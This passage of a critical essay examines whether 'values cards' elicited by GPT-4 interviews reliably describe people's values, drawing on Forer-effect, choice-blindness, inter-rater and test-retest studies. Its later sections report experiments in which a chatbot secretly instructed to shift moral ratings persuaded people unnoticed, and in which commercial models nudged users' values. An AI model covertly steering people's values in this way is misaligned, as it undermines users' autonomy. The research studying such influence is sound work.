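A participant who chose the abortion question might receive a card about helping a person make her own informed decision. A card from the parenting question about instilling discipline would probably rank too low to be shown to her, but one about helping a child discover what he cares about might be shown. The cards she saw from other questions therefore already resembled what she had just said about abortion, and half the candidates were also proven favourites. It is unsurprising that participants chose such cards as often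 as cards from their own question, and this result doesn't tell us how a typical card would fare.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are "highly contextual", and give this as a reason for not averaging them. If that is right, a randomly chosen card about advising a frightened young woman should be less useful for a question about the weapons that rioters used, and a true difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to reconcile with their theory. The preselection also resolves this puzzle, because the software picked out the few cards that are not tied to their contexts, and cards in general could still be.

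The figures are also imprecise. With 500 participants and six cards each, there were at most 3,000 showings. If these split evenly between the two kinds of card, chance could produce a gap of about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, or more if some people tended to pick many cards and others few. The result therefore rules out a large preference for cards from one's own question, but only among preselected cards. Drawing the six cards at random would make a much better test, as would including some cards written to be unsuitable.

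Generality can also come from vagueness. The researchers note that because a language model writes the cards, they can tune how specific the cards are so that the cards generalise to new situations. A less specific card applies to more situations, but also to more people. If a card is vague enough to fit everyone, a participant's agreement that it fits her carries no information.

### Why people accept descriptions that fit anyone

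Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1949, when Bertram Forer published an experiment on his own students. He gave 39 of them a personality test and, a week later, gave each one a sketch supposedly based on the results. On average, the students rated how well the sketch described them at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. They had all received the same sketch, which Forer had put together largely from an astrology book. One of its statements was that the reader sometimes has serious doubts about having made the right decision.

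Later researchers repeated the experiment many times, and the tendency to accept such sketches is now called the Forer or Barnum effect. A 1985 review by Dickson and Kelly found that people accept a sketch more readily if they believe it was written specifically for them, and if it is flattering. Both conditions hold for values cards. Participants see a card at the end of a conversation about themselves, and the card can list only things they would be proud to care about, since the format excludes anything that is merely a means to an end.

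Norman Sundberg's 1955 study is the closest to what values cards need. He gave 44 students the MMPI, a standard personality inventory, then showed each one a genuine interpretation of their answers and a fake one made of general statements. More than half said the fake described them better.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose people endorse an accurate card with probability *r* and an inaccurate one with probability *w*. If a fraction π of all cards is accurate, the share of people who endorse their cards is

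$$E = r\pi + w(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{E-w}{r-w}$$

In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. This example treats that figure as the overall rate at which people endorse their cards, and assumes that they endorse 95% of accurate cards. If they endorse only 20% of inaccurate cards, about 92% of the cards are accurate. That share falls to about 61% if they endorse 80% of inaccurate cards, and to about 2% if they endorse 89%. The trial could not measure how often people endorse inaccurate cards, because no participant judged a foil, a card known to be inaccurate.

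Values cards should have a lower *w* than Forer's sketch, at least when they are specific. Many people would reject the card that lists "sensations of openness or constriction" as signs of whether they mean what they are saying. The Religious Adherence card is closer to Forer's sketch, because almost any believer could accept its policy of attending to actions that align with the user's religious beliefs.

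The Forer effect concerns descriptions that are true of nearly everyone, but people can also accept descriptions that are false of them. Studies of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped for another, show this. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. In the rest, they often gave reasons, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

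People may not care much about choices between faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran the same kind of test with moral opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on paper. When they turned back to the page, a hidden slip had come off, so some of their ratings now stood next to statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked them to explain their positions. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

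The trial unintentionally did something similar to this swap. When GPT-4 judged that a participant's card expressed the same value as an existing one, the participant received the existing card, and 95% of users later felt that their final card represented them well. This is reassuring if GPT-4 matched the cards correctly, but the choice blindness experiments suggest that many participants could also have approved of a wrongly matched card.

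Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to a statement regardless of its content. In an American survey experiment, Schuman and Presser (1981) asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals. About 60% of the first group agreed, as did about 57% of the second. A chatbot that asks "does this card accurately reflect what you value?" invites the same bias, particularly when participants are paid and must accept the card to continue.

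Conversation might also change the values it is supposed to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered experiment, randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written response to it. All then wrote advice and filled in a values questionnaire. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal values. A card that someone endorses right after such a conversation may therefore describe her values accurately at that moment, but not an hour earlier or a week later. The 71% who said that the process clarified their thinking may have discovered what they already cared about, or come to care about something slightly different.

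Edelman and colleagues make much the same point about other methods. They criticise value statements written as free text because, after a long dialogue with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have reported themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. User satisfaction may then reflect either good elicitation or subtle manipulation. They think a structured format protects against this. The format does exclude slogans and make a card easier to inspect, but their objection also applies to the values card interview, because GPT-4 can put its own suggestion into the format as easily as the participant's.

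### What participants' approval can support

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that Forer's students could only rate a finished sketch, whereas people in the trial supplied the material for their cards and could ask for changes until they were satisfied. Correcting a card provides information that simply agreeing with it does not. Some interviews also produced details too specific for an astrology book. Klingefjord described to Prolific a Christian woman who had had an abortion when she was young and who explained the particular kindness she had needed then. It would help to know how many participants asked for changes and whether they got them, since the Christian participant with the Religious Adherence card asked for changes and did not get them.

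The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that participants said their cards represented what they care about even better than their own first responses did. This is a better test than rating a card alone, because participants had something to compare it with. But a hasty first message to a chatbot is a weak comparison, and participants might prefer a well-written GPT-4 card even if it described someone else's values.

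According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, the chatbot interviewer double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds" or settling for a value that merely sounds good. This check is sensible, but it can't replace outside evidence. If the chatbot checks by asking the participant, the answer is another endorsement, with the same weaknesses as the previous one.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a related study, asked 20 people to judge what a chatbot had inferred about them from a month of casual chat. It also included two outside checks, a blind test with false personas and a comparison of the chatbot's predictions with questionnaire scores. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values, although the predictions had systematically overestimated how much people value self-direction and underestimated how much they value tradition.

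The most important reply is that endorsement may be the right thing to measure. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values that could shape a public AI system, and one of their criteria was legitimacy, meaning that the people affected recognise and endorse the values used. A vote counts whether or not it describes what the voter attends to in daily life. Similarly, if citizens read a card, understand it and are willing to have it count as their contribution, that is a good reason to count it, even if GPT-4 supplied some of the words. For this use, the survey provides direct evidence, and its results are good.

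I think this reply succeeds for some of the purposes of values cards, but it has two limits. First, consent counts for less when people misunderstand what they are consenting to, and the Christian participant had heard that her card would not affect other users. Second, participants approved of a process whose consequences they had not seen. The Meaning Alignment Institute notes that nobody had used a model trained on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had effects that some people disliked. The trial paper also lists questions that participants were not asked, including whether they thought the right group of people had been consulted.

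A card can also be used to describe a person. Its legitimacy does not make that description accurate, and 89.1% approval without a foil is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Later runs

In its first report, the institute proposed a graph covering 100 questions instead of three, with participants from around the world, at a cost of about $50,000. Klingefjord told Prolific in January 2024 that the team was looking into a graph ten times the size of the first. In the trial paper, he and his colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred the model.

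The larger graph seems to have been synthetic. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data according to the theory, train an open model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the model within four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists the project as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", funded and in progress. Synthetic cards come from a language model instead of interviews, so even if the project succeeded, it would not show whether a new group of people recognised themselves in their cards. Klingefjord's final report on the grant gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

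No one seems to have published a second run with human participants. When Edelman and colleagues argued for the method in December 2025, their evidence was still the 500-person trial, and they listed as an open question whether the approach can scale to larger and more diverse populations.

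## Do different interviewers and coders reach the same description?

So far, only the person a values card describes has judged it, which doesn't show whether anyone else would have written the same card. Klingefjord and colleagues report no agreement statistic for two interviewers drawing cards from the same person, two coders writing cards from the same transcript, or two judges deciding whether a pair of cards expresses the same value.

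One interviewer might ask the manager whose card is Honest Exchange about her last performance review and hear how she watches for phrasings that staff could misread. Another might ask whom she admires and hear about an old boss who never interrupted anyone. The resulting cards would differ even if every coder read each transcript the same way. If a single transcript contained both stories, one coder might build the card on the phrasings and another on the boss. A judge with a loose idea of sameness could then file all these cards under "listening well" and report that everyone agreed, so the rule for matching cards needs to be set first.

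### How the trial matched cards

In the 500-person trial, the software compared each new card with the pool of earlier ones. It found the cards with the nearest embeddings, using only the policies and not the title or summary. A prompt then asked a language model whether any of them expressed the same value, according to four criteria:

- Following either card would mean paying attention to exactly the same things.
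- A person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what she cares about.
- Both cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind both cards would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and would want to correct both cards.

These criteria are strict, but two of them depend on how people would react, which the language model had to guess. The participant who received an older card could object to a bad match, but the person the older card came from never saw the new one.

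About 485 finished interviews produced 85 distinct cards, or nearly six interviews per card. Many Americans may attend to exactly the same things when they think about these three questions, or the model may have applied the criteria more loosely than they were written. Having a second judge assess the same pairs would help show which explanation is right.

The order of the interviews can also change the result. Suppose card B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. If A arrives first, B merges into it and C starts a new entry, so the pool has two cards. If B arrives first, A and C both merge into it, so the pool has one.

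Some of the trial's findings depend on these merges. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, Informed Autonomy, came up in 22% of the conversations. The researchers treat these women as experts and cite this card's rise in the rankings as evidence that the process moves experts' values to the top. A stricter judge might have split Informed Autonomy into several less common values, and a looser one might have made it more common.

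The only check on the matching is that 95% of users felt their merged card represented them well. This doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, because each card had one rater, who judged how well it represented them, not whether the merged cards described the same value. A participant can feel well represented by two cards that she would call different values. The figure also doesn't show whether the software kept apart cards that it should have merged. The researchers believe further tweaks could raise the figure to 99%, but it would still measure satisfaction rather than agreement.

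### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To measure agreement on matching, a researcher would give two coders the same pairs of cards and have them work separately. Suppose they judge 100 pairs with these results:

| | Coder B: same | Coder B: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: same | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Coder A: different | 5 | 84 | 89 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

They agree on 90 pairs out of 100. But most pairs of cards are obviously different, so two coders who answered at random, each saying "different" 89% of the time, would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

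$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both coders would say "same" in .11 × .11 of cases and "different" in .89 × .89, for a total of .804. Kappa is therefore (.90 − .804)/(1 − .804), or about .49, which means the coders achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

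A coder who answered "different" every time would agree with Coder A on 89 pairs but have a kappa of 0. The table also shows that the coders often disagreed about which pairs were the same. At least one coder said "same" for 16 pairs, but both said it for only 6 of those.

When one answer is very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, even if both coders are careful. The trial's 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and in nearly all of them the two cards are plainly different, so a random sample would contain few difficult cases. A better test would use pairs that the embedding search ranked as close, and would report agreement on "same" judgments separately.

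Kappa can be much lower in real data than in the example, even when raw agreement is almost the same. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to the situation a language model had listed it for. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two coders, was only .073. That implies that chance alone would have produced nearly 90% agreement, because the annotators gave one particular answer almost every time.

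### Coders who read the same text

The closest evidence on coders comes from researchers who label texts with Schwartz's values. Their coders choose from a fixed list, but someone who writes a card must also put the value into words, so agreement on cards would probably be lower.

Coders agree fairly well on clear texts. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of .81 for two annotators who marked which values were present in 240 texts written by a language model. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, two per text, choosing each text's main value from a list of ten. The two annotators agreed on 62.4% of texts (kappa .58). These texts were probably easier than most, since two language models had already agreed on the main value of each. At least one annotator chose the models' label for 95% of texts, but both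 chose it for only 61.1%. When only one did, the other may often have picked a related value that was also plausible.

Ordinary writing is harder to code consistently. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for how strongly each expressed the 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts, after training and a short test. The average correlation between two people's rankings of the 19 values for the same post was .201. It rose to .260 when the researchers compared each person with the average of the post's other raters, and it tended to be higher for posts with more raters.

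Epstein and colleagues rightly call this measure extremely conservative. If two people each see exactly one value in a post, but not the same one, the correlation is about −.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the calculation drops the post. The .201 is therefore not comparable with a kappa, and it is more useful for comparing one kind of rater with another.

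The averages also hide that people agreed more about some values than others. One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed widely about humility. Across all posts, people disagreed most about humility and caring, with individuals typically 1.6 points from the consensus. Humility was also the least reliable scale in Schwartz's longest questionnaire, so people may differ about what the word covers.

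Averaging ratings from more coders improves reliability for the same reason that adding items to a questionnaire does. If two coders' ratings correlate at .20, the average of 16 coders' ratings has a reliability of .80. But averaging works only for numbers. A team can combine 16 values cards only by rewriting them, which again requires someone's judgement.

The Touché corpora, built for competitions in detecting values automatically, are among the largest collections of such labels. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes 9,324 arguments. Three crowdworkers answered 54 yes/no questions about each argument, such as whether it appeals to being just. A statistical tool merged their answers, and the researchers inspected 727 arguments by hand, including those where the tool rated yes and no about equally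 likely.

Raw agreement would be a poor measure of reliability for such data because much of it could arise by chance. In the merged labels, "be daring" applies to 0.9% of the arguments. Two workers who each said yes at that rate, at random, would agree 98% of the time. For "be just", which applies to 24%, they would agree 64% of the time. Some of the workers' answers are also likely to be hasty. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that workers spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument in an earlier set, most of which went into the larger corpus, or about three seconds per question.

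*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes a more demanding procedure for a later Touché corpus of news articles and manifestos. Annotators had to highlight the shortest stretch of text that expressed a value before they labelled it. Card writers could follow the same rule and tie each policy to the participant's own words. A second coder could then see whether the two disagreed about the passage or its meaning.

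### Models as coders

In the trial, language models wrote the cards and matched them, so agreement between models also matters. In *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), 12 models rated 245 conversations from the researchers' own chat logs. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the models rated how strongly one speaker showed it, from 1 to 5, or answered "no data". On average, two models' ratings of the same conversation differed by 0.84 points, compared with 1.6 if both models had picked numbers at random.

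That figure covers only the cases in which both models gave a rating, about a third of all possible comparisons. Individual models found something to rate between 25.5% and 75.2% of the time. The models therefore probably agreed least on whether a conversation shows a value at all, which a card writer has to decide first.

Agreement looked better when Koo and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over a whole chat log. The rankings of the ten values then correlated at .81 across models, but at only .69 for the log with the fewest conversations. Some of this agreement may not come from the conversations, because a model with little evidence could give the ranking that most people share.

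Models can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. In Epstein and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-4o initially scored .165, below the human level. After further training on the posts that people agreed about most, it scored .294, about as good as the average of eight or more people. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ratings of chatbot responses, with a weighted kappa of .21 between a model and a person and .10 between two people. A model that always gives the typical answer will be closer to each person than two people with different quirks are to each other. Such a model is useful for describing how a crowd reads a text, but a values card is supposed to capture what is not typical about someone.

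### Agreement reached by discussion

Many researchers report how much their coders agreed after discussing their codes, which can be far more than they agreed before. Garcia, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, report both. They interviewed 14 scientists about fictional cases of research misconduct, before and after a year of discussions about values in science. One coder sorted the values in all the answers into categories such as ethical, legal and economic, and two others separately coded about a fifth of the quotes. Fleiss's kappa was about .53 for the values and .39 for the type of moral reasoning. The three coders then talked until they agreed on every item.

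The coders had decided to continue until they reached 100% agreement, so that figure is not evidence of reliability. It shows that three colleagues could settle on a label, but another three might have settled on a different one, and one of the original three had already coded the whole set. Discussion is a good way to correct mistakes and sharpen definitions, but the coders would then need to code new quotes separately to show that it had helped.

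Even the .53 covers only part of the task. The original coder had already divided the interviews into quotes that expressed a value, so the others did not have to notice that a value was there. The coders also had to decide whether a scientist was repeating a value or raising a new one, which is much like deciding whether two cards match. They settled this entirely by discussion, so there is no independent check on Garcia and colleagues' count of unique values, which rose from 270 to 360 over the year.

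Discussion can also show why coders disagree. For *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset about values in different cultures, five annotators labelled prompts alone and then met to work through the hard cases. Some had given a label only when a matching keyword appeared, while others had given every label that might be relevant. They had been following different rules without knowing it, and they adopted the more inclusive one. Card writers must likewise choose whether to include every policy the transcript supports or only those the person stressed. A written rule would probably prevent some of their disagreements.

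### Two interviewers and one person

Studies of coders can't show whether a second interviewer would have drawn the same material from the person. In the trial, the same chatbot interviewed everyone, which removes differences between interviewers but also hides any bias the chatbot has. If GPT-4 tended to steer people towards personal growth, every card would lean that way and no one could tell from the data.

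The closest older method is laddering, an interview that marketing researchers use to trace a particular choice back to a value. The interviewer asks what distinguishes the product a person prefers, then repeatedly asks why each answer matters to her. In an example from Reynolds and Gutman's 1988 guide, a person says she prefers flavoured chips because their strong taste makes her eat less of them, which keeps her from getting fat, which gives her a better figure, which helps her self-esteem. Analysts sort the phrases from all the interviews into codes, count how often one code leads to another, and map the common links.

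Laddering keeps the whole chain, including steps that matter only as a means. A values card would leave out the strong taste, because this person cares about it only as a way of eating less. Laddering loses detail later, when analysts sort the phrases into codes, and the ladder above ends in a word as general as anything on Schwartz's list. A card keeps the detail, which makes it harder to compare with other cards.

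Reynolds and Gutman saw this trade-off in their own coding. Broad codes make it easy to find the same link in several people, but they lose meaning. Their guide recommends checking the codes across several coders. In 1995, Grunert and Grunert argued that the categories should be ones that consumers and the users of the results share, not the researcher's own. Because researchers write new codes for each laddering study, an agreement figure from a study of snacks is weak evidence about a study of pensions. Such figures also cover only the coding of finished interviews. Another interviewer might have stopped at "a better figure", or pressed the person for one more reason until she invented it.

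Axies, a method that Liscio and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the variation by first having people agree on a list of values for each context. Annotators read what members of the public have written about one subject and note the values they find, while software picks out texts unlike those they have already seen. The annotators then merge their lists. In the first test, six annotators made lists for Covid-19 measures and for sustainable energy. Liscio and colleagues report that the lists were consistent across annotators and that crowdworkers could understand them.

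A list like this falls between Schwartz's questionnaire and a values card, since it is specific to a subject but the same for everyone. People who agree on the list may still disagree about which values a given person holds. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) uses a comparable list, from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. One of its labels, "(Anti) market segment", covers both positive and negative uses, so two coders could agree on it for people who want opposite things. The researchers dropped "Necessity" because they did not consider it a well-formulated value.

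A direct test of the chatbot interview would be to interview each person twice. Half would talk to the same chatbot both times, and the other half would switch to one built on a different model or prompt for the second interview. Any extra disagreement in the group that switched would come from the change of interviewer.

### Error or a real difference of interpretation

Low agreement does not always mean someone made a mistake. Epstein and colleagues argue that people see different values in the same post because they bring different perspectives to it. In their data, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts for 8 of the 19 values. Their personalized model, which used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, made predictions that correlated with that person's ratings at .334, compared with .294 for the model that predicted the consensus. Disagreement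 caused only by carelessness would not be predictable in this way, but the improvement is small and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) goes further and encourages disagreement. Some annotators had a guided conversation about their lived experience before labelling. They agreed less and produced a wider variety of labels than annotators who did not have the conversation, and their written reasons relied less on the text and more on what they knew from their lives. This is useful for learning how a text affects different readers, but it would be harmful when writing another person's values card, because the writer's own life is irrelevant to it.

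Other disagreements come from different standards of evidence. Koo and colleagues found that when a conversation barely touched on a value, Gemma 3 often gave the lowest rating, meaning that the speaker rejected the value, while GPT-5.2 answered "no data". After they rewrote the prompt to explain the difference, Gemma gave that rating 359 times in the same conversations, down from 767. They regard many of the remaining cases as differences over how much evidence a rating should require, and decline to call either model more correct.

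Values cards call for a stricter standard because each is a claim about a particular person. What a post expresses may depend partly on who reads it, but what the manager listens for when she gives feedback does not depend on who reads her transcript. If one coder writes that she watches for misunderstandings and another that she watches for signs of hurt, both may be partly right. But if the cards contradict each other, at least one is wrong, however carefully the coders read.

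Coders could help separate the causes of disagreement by coding the same transcripts twice, a few weeks apart. If a coder's two readings match each other but not her colleague's, she is reading consistently, and the two coders can compare their rules. If her own readings differ, the task is too vague or she is working too fast. The participant could then choose between the two coders' cards without knowing who wrote which. Koo and colleagues note that outside annotators lack the context and history that people in a conversation share, which is a reason to involve the participant.

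## Does the same value come out a second time?

Only a second interview can show whether a person would describe the same value again. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed each of their 500 participants once, so the trial gives no test-retest evidence, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of a values-card interview since. Garcia and colleagues came closest, questioning 14 scientists twice, a year apart. But the scientists spent that year in discussions meant to change how they thought about values, so a different answer the second time was the hoped-for result, not a sign of error.

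A month of ordinary conversation could give a partial test. Yun and colleagues had participants chat for that long with a chatbot called Day, whose instructions told it to act like a curious friend and did not mention values. A researcher with similar records could infer someone's values from the first two weeks and again from the last two, then compare the results without a second interview.

### Scoring a repeat when the answer is text

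Repeating an interview gives two short texts, rather than the two sets of numbers a repeated questionnaire would give. The simplest way to compare the texts is to apply the trial's matching rule and count how often both interviews lead to the same card. The trial's software would first need to change, because it replaces a new card with any matching one already in the pool. It could show a returning participant her own first card, which she would probably accept, and the record would show a perfect repeat. Instead, the software should write the second card without consulting the pool, and a judge should then compare the two cards.

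The match rate also has to be higher than the rate at which two different people get the same card. Among the trial's 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, 22% ended in the card Informed Autonomy. Two people from that group would therefore both get this card about 5% of the time, and would sometimes match on other cards too.

Counting shared policies measures partial agreement between two cards. Suppose the manager with the Honest Exchange card has a second interview, and the new card keeps two of her four policies, attention to precise phrasings and to openings for the other person, but replaces the other two with policies about signs that the listener is upset. The cards share two of six distinct policies, an overlap of one third. This measure is more informative than a yes or no, but someone must decide whether each pair of policies is the same, so disagreements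 between coders affect the result.

The third method asks the person herself to judge. A few weeks after the second interview, she sees both of her cards and a stranger's card for the same question, unlabelled and in random order, and rates how well each fits her. If she prefers both of her own cards to the stranger's, both probably describe something real about her, even if they differ. If she rates the stranger's card as highly as her own, a match between her two cards means little.

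Two interviews can produce different cards without either having failed, because people can hold several values that bear on one kind of choice and the interviewer usually stops after finding one. If the manager has four and each is equally likely to come up, even a flawless interviewer would find the same one twice only a quarter of the time. The Christian participant whose card was called Religious Adherence also told the chatbot that she now thinks about how others would feel. Another interview might have stopped there and produced a card about compassion. A fair retest would therefore need several interviews per person, or at least a second interview that ends by asking whether the first card also fits.

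### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

The nearest evidence comes from studies that repeated choices rather than interviews. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the first of two studies, 19 of the 30 recruits answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. In the second, 52 of 82 did, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session.

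In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time spent waiting, hours they could work afterwards and level of obesity. On the three easy repeated pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard ones, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on average. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

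Two answers conflict more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time and the other 14% will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × .86 × .14). Allowing for how much people varied around that average, about 20% of the group would have reversed their answer if the researchers had asked about a hard pair only twice. The answers were still far from random, since a person who tossed a coin 20 times would depart from the more frequent result about 41% of the time, compared with the 14% average here.

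Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On one hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were least consistent when a statistical model of their other choices rated the two patients almost equally, so people reverse themselves mostly when the options are close. A question that divides the public can still be easy for one person, and the Christian participant had no doubts about abortion. But when someone finds a choice hard, a second interview about it will probably be less likely to produce the same value.

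Boerstler and colleagues also tried to identify which features each person weighed, which is closer to what a values card records. They fitted a separate model to each session's choices and had the models predict all 5.76 million possible pairs in the second study. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error. Models of two such sessions agreed on only 88.6% of the pairs, because 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly. More than half of the disagreement between real sessions can therefore be explained without any change of mind.

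Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of the pairs, so by this measure a person resembled herself only about six percentage points more than she resembled a stranger. The true difference is probably larger, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, which made them steadier than models based on one session. Agreement between strangers would probably have been lower if they had also been compared one session at a time.

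A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It began with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. This time the patients differed in eight features. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The people who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, which would make these figures too low.

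Keswani and colleagues then divided people by how steady their answers and their models were. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were steady on both measures and the 153 who were unsteady on both. The steady people gradually relied on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and started to take shortcuts. A company building an AI system to follow their judgement would want to learn from the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers conclude that future methods need to ask people for their reasons.

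This is a good argument for something like a values card, but people's reasons also change as they give them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that, in interviews about the same kind of decision, four participants changed their view of whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This person's account at the end of the conversation differed from the one at the start, and a single interview would have recorded only one of them.

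### When the interviewer changes the answer

A chatbot influences people's answers in addition to the effect of being asked. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

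For four of the events, the chatbot had secret instructions to move the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had answered above 5 and for strictness if the participant had answered below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated all the events again after 14 to 16 days.

| | Before the chat | Right after | Two weeks later |
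|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings at the two-week follow-up were not significantly different from those right after the chat, so it is safer to say that the shift lasted than to say, as Teng and colleagues do, that it grew. Participants liked both chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the persuasion. The chats had little consistent effect on how much punishment people recommended, so a change in one moral judgement did not reliably spread even to a closely related one.

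A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on a second occasion without any persuasion. The researchers found no such drift right after the unrelated chats. Over the following two weeks, however, events that people had first rated above 5 did drift down after unrelated chats, so part of the long-term drop in the leniency group may have happened without the persuasion.

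For values interviews, the control condition is the more important weakness. People in the unrelated chats never discussed the event they had just rated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of thinking about the event for five minutes with an attentive partner. A neutral conversation about the same event would be much closer to a values interview.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* comes nearer to that condition. In that experiment, people either talked a dilemma through with a commercial model or read a fixed AI-written text about it. Participants advised people facing three real dilemmas and answered a different third of the PVQ-RR after each one. The conversation lasted up to ten minutes and came just before the second piece of advice. The model had instructions to support people's reasoning without recommending anything, and these named no values.

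Right after the conversation, people who had chatted favored personal over social values more than people who had read the text, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference was effectively zero (−0.06 to +0.08). The typical session took under half an hour, so the shift disappeared within minutes. The people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the task, and the extra thinking time may account for some of the shift.

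These two experiments give only a rough idea of what an interviewer instructed to draw people out would do. That interviewer has no target, so the size of the shifts that Teng and colleagues produced does not carry over. But their chatbot was told to present itself as neutral, restate the participant's reasons, raise new considerations as questions and end every turn with a question, and the values interviewer also restates what people say and asks another question. A question can steer people as well as an argument can, and even without instructions to push people in some direction, a model can do so through its own habits. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all moved people the same way.

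A values interview may also affect a participant for longer than a chat about a stranger's dilemma, because she talks about her own life and then approves a written statement about herself. The paper on the compass experiment cites a 30-minute exercise, designed to strengthen people's concern for others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. The most reasonable guess is that a values interview shifts people's general priorities slightly and briefly, and has a larger and longer-lasting effect on the particular value they discussed, but nobody has measured either effect.

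A shift like this can make a values interview look more repeatable than it is. If GPT-4 nudges the manager towards personal growth both times, her two cards will match, and both will be slightly wrong. She may also remember phrases from the first card and repeat them a week later. There were signs of such borrowing in the compass experiment, where people's written advice shared more words with their own chat than with someone else's chat about the same dilemma.

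A few changes would improve the design. Participants could write down what they pay attention to before they meet the chatbot. The second interview could use a different model and a differently worded question about the same kind of choice, as the compass experiment used a different third of the questionnaire each time. The delay between interviews should be long enough for people to forget the wording of the first card.

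### Learning or error?

Defenders of values cards can reply that a changed answer may be an improvement. Charles Taylor argued in his 1977 essay on human agency that what a person cares about may be vague until she tries to put it into words, and that her formulation partly settles what it is. On this view, an interview that leaves someone's value unchanged may not have accomplished much.

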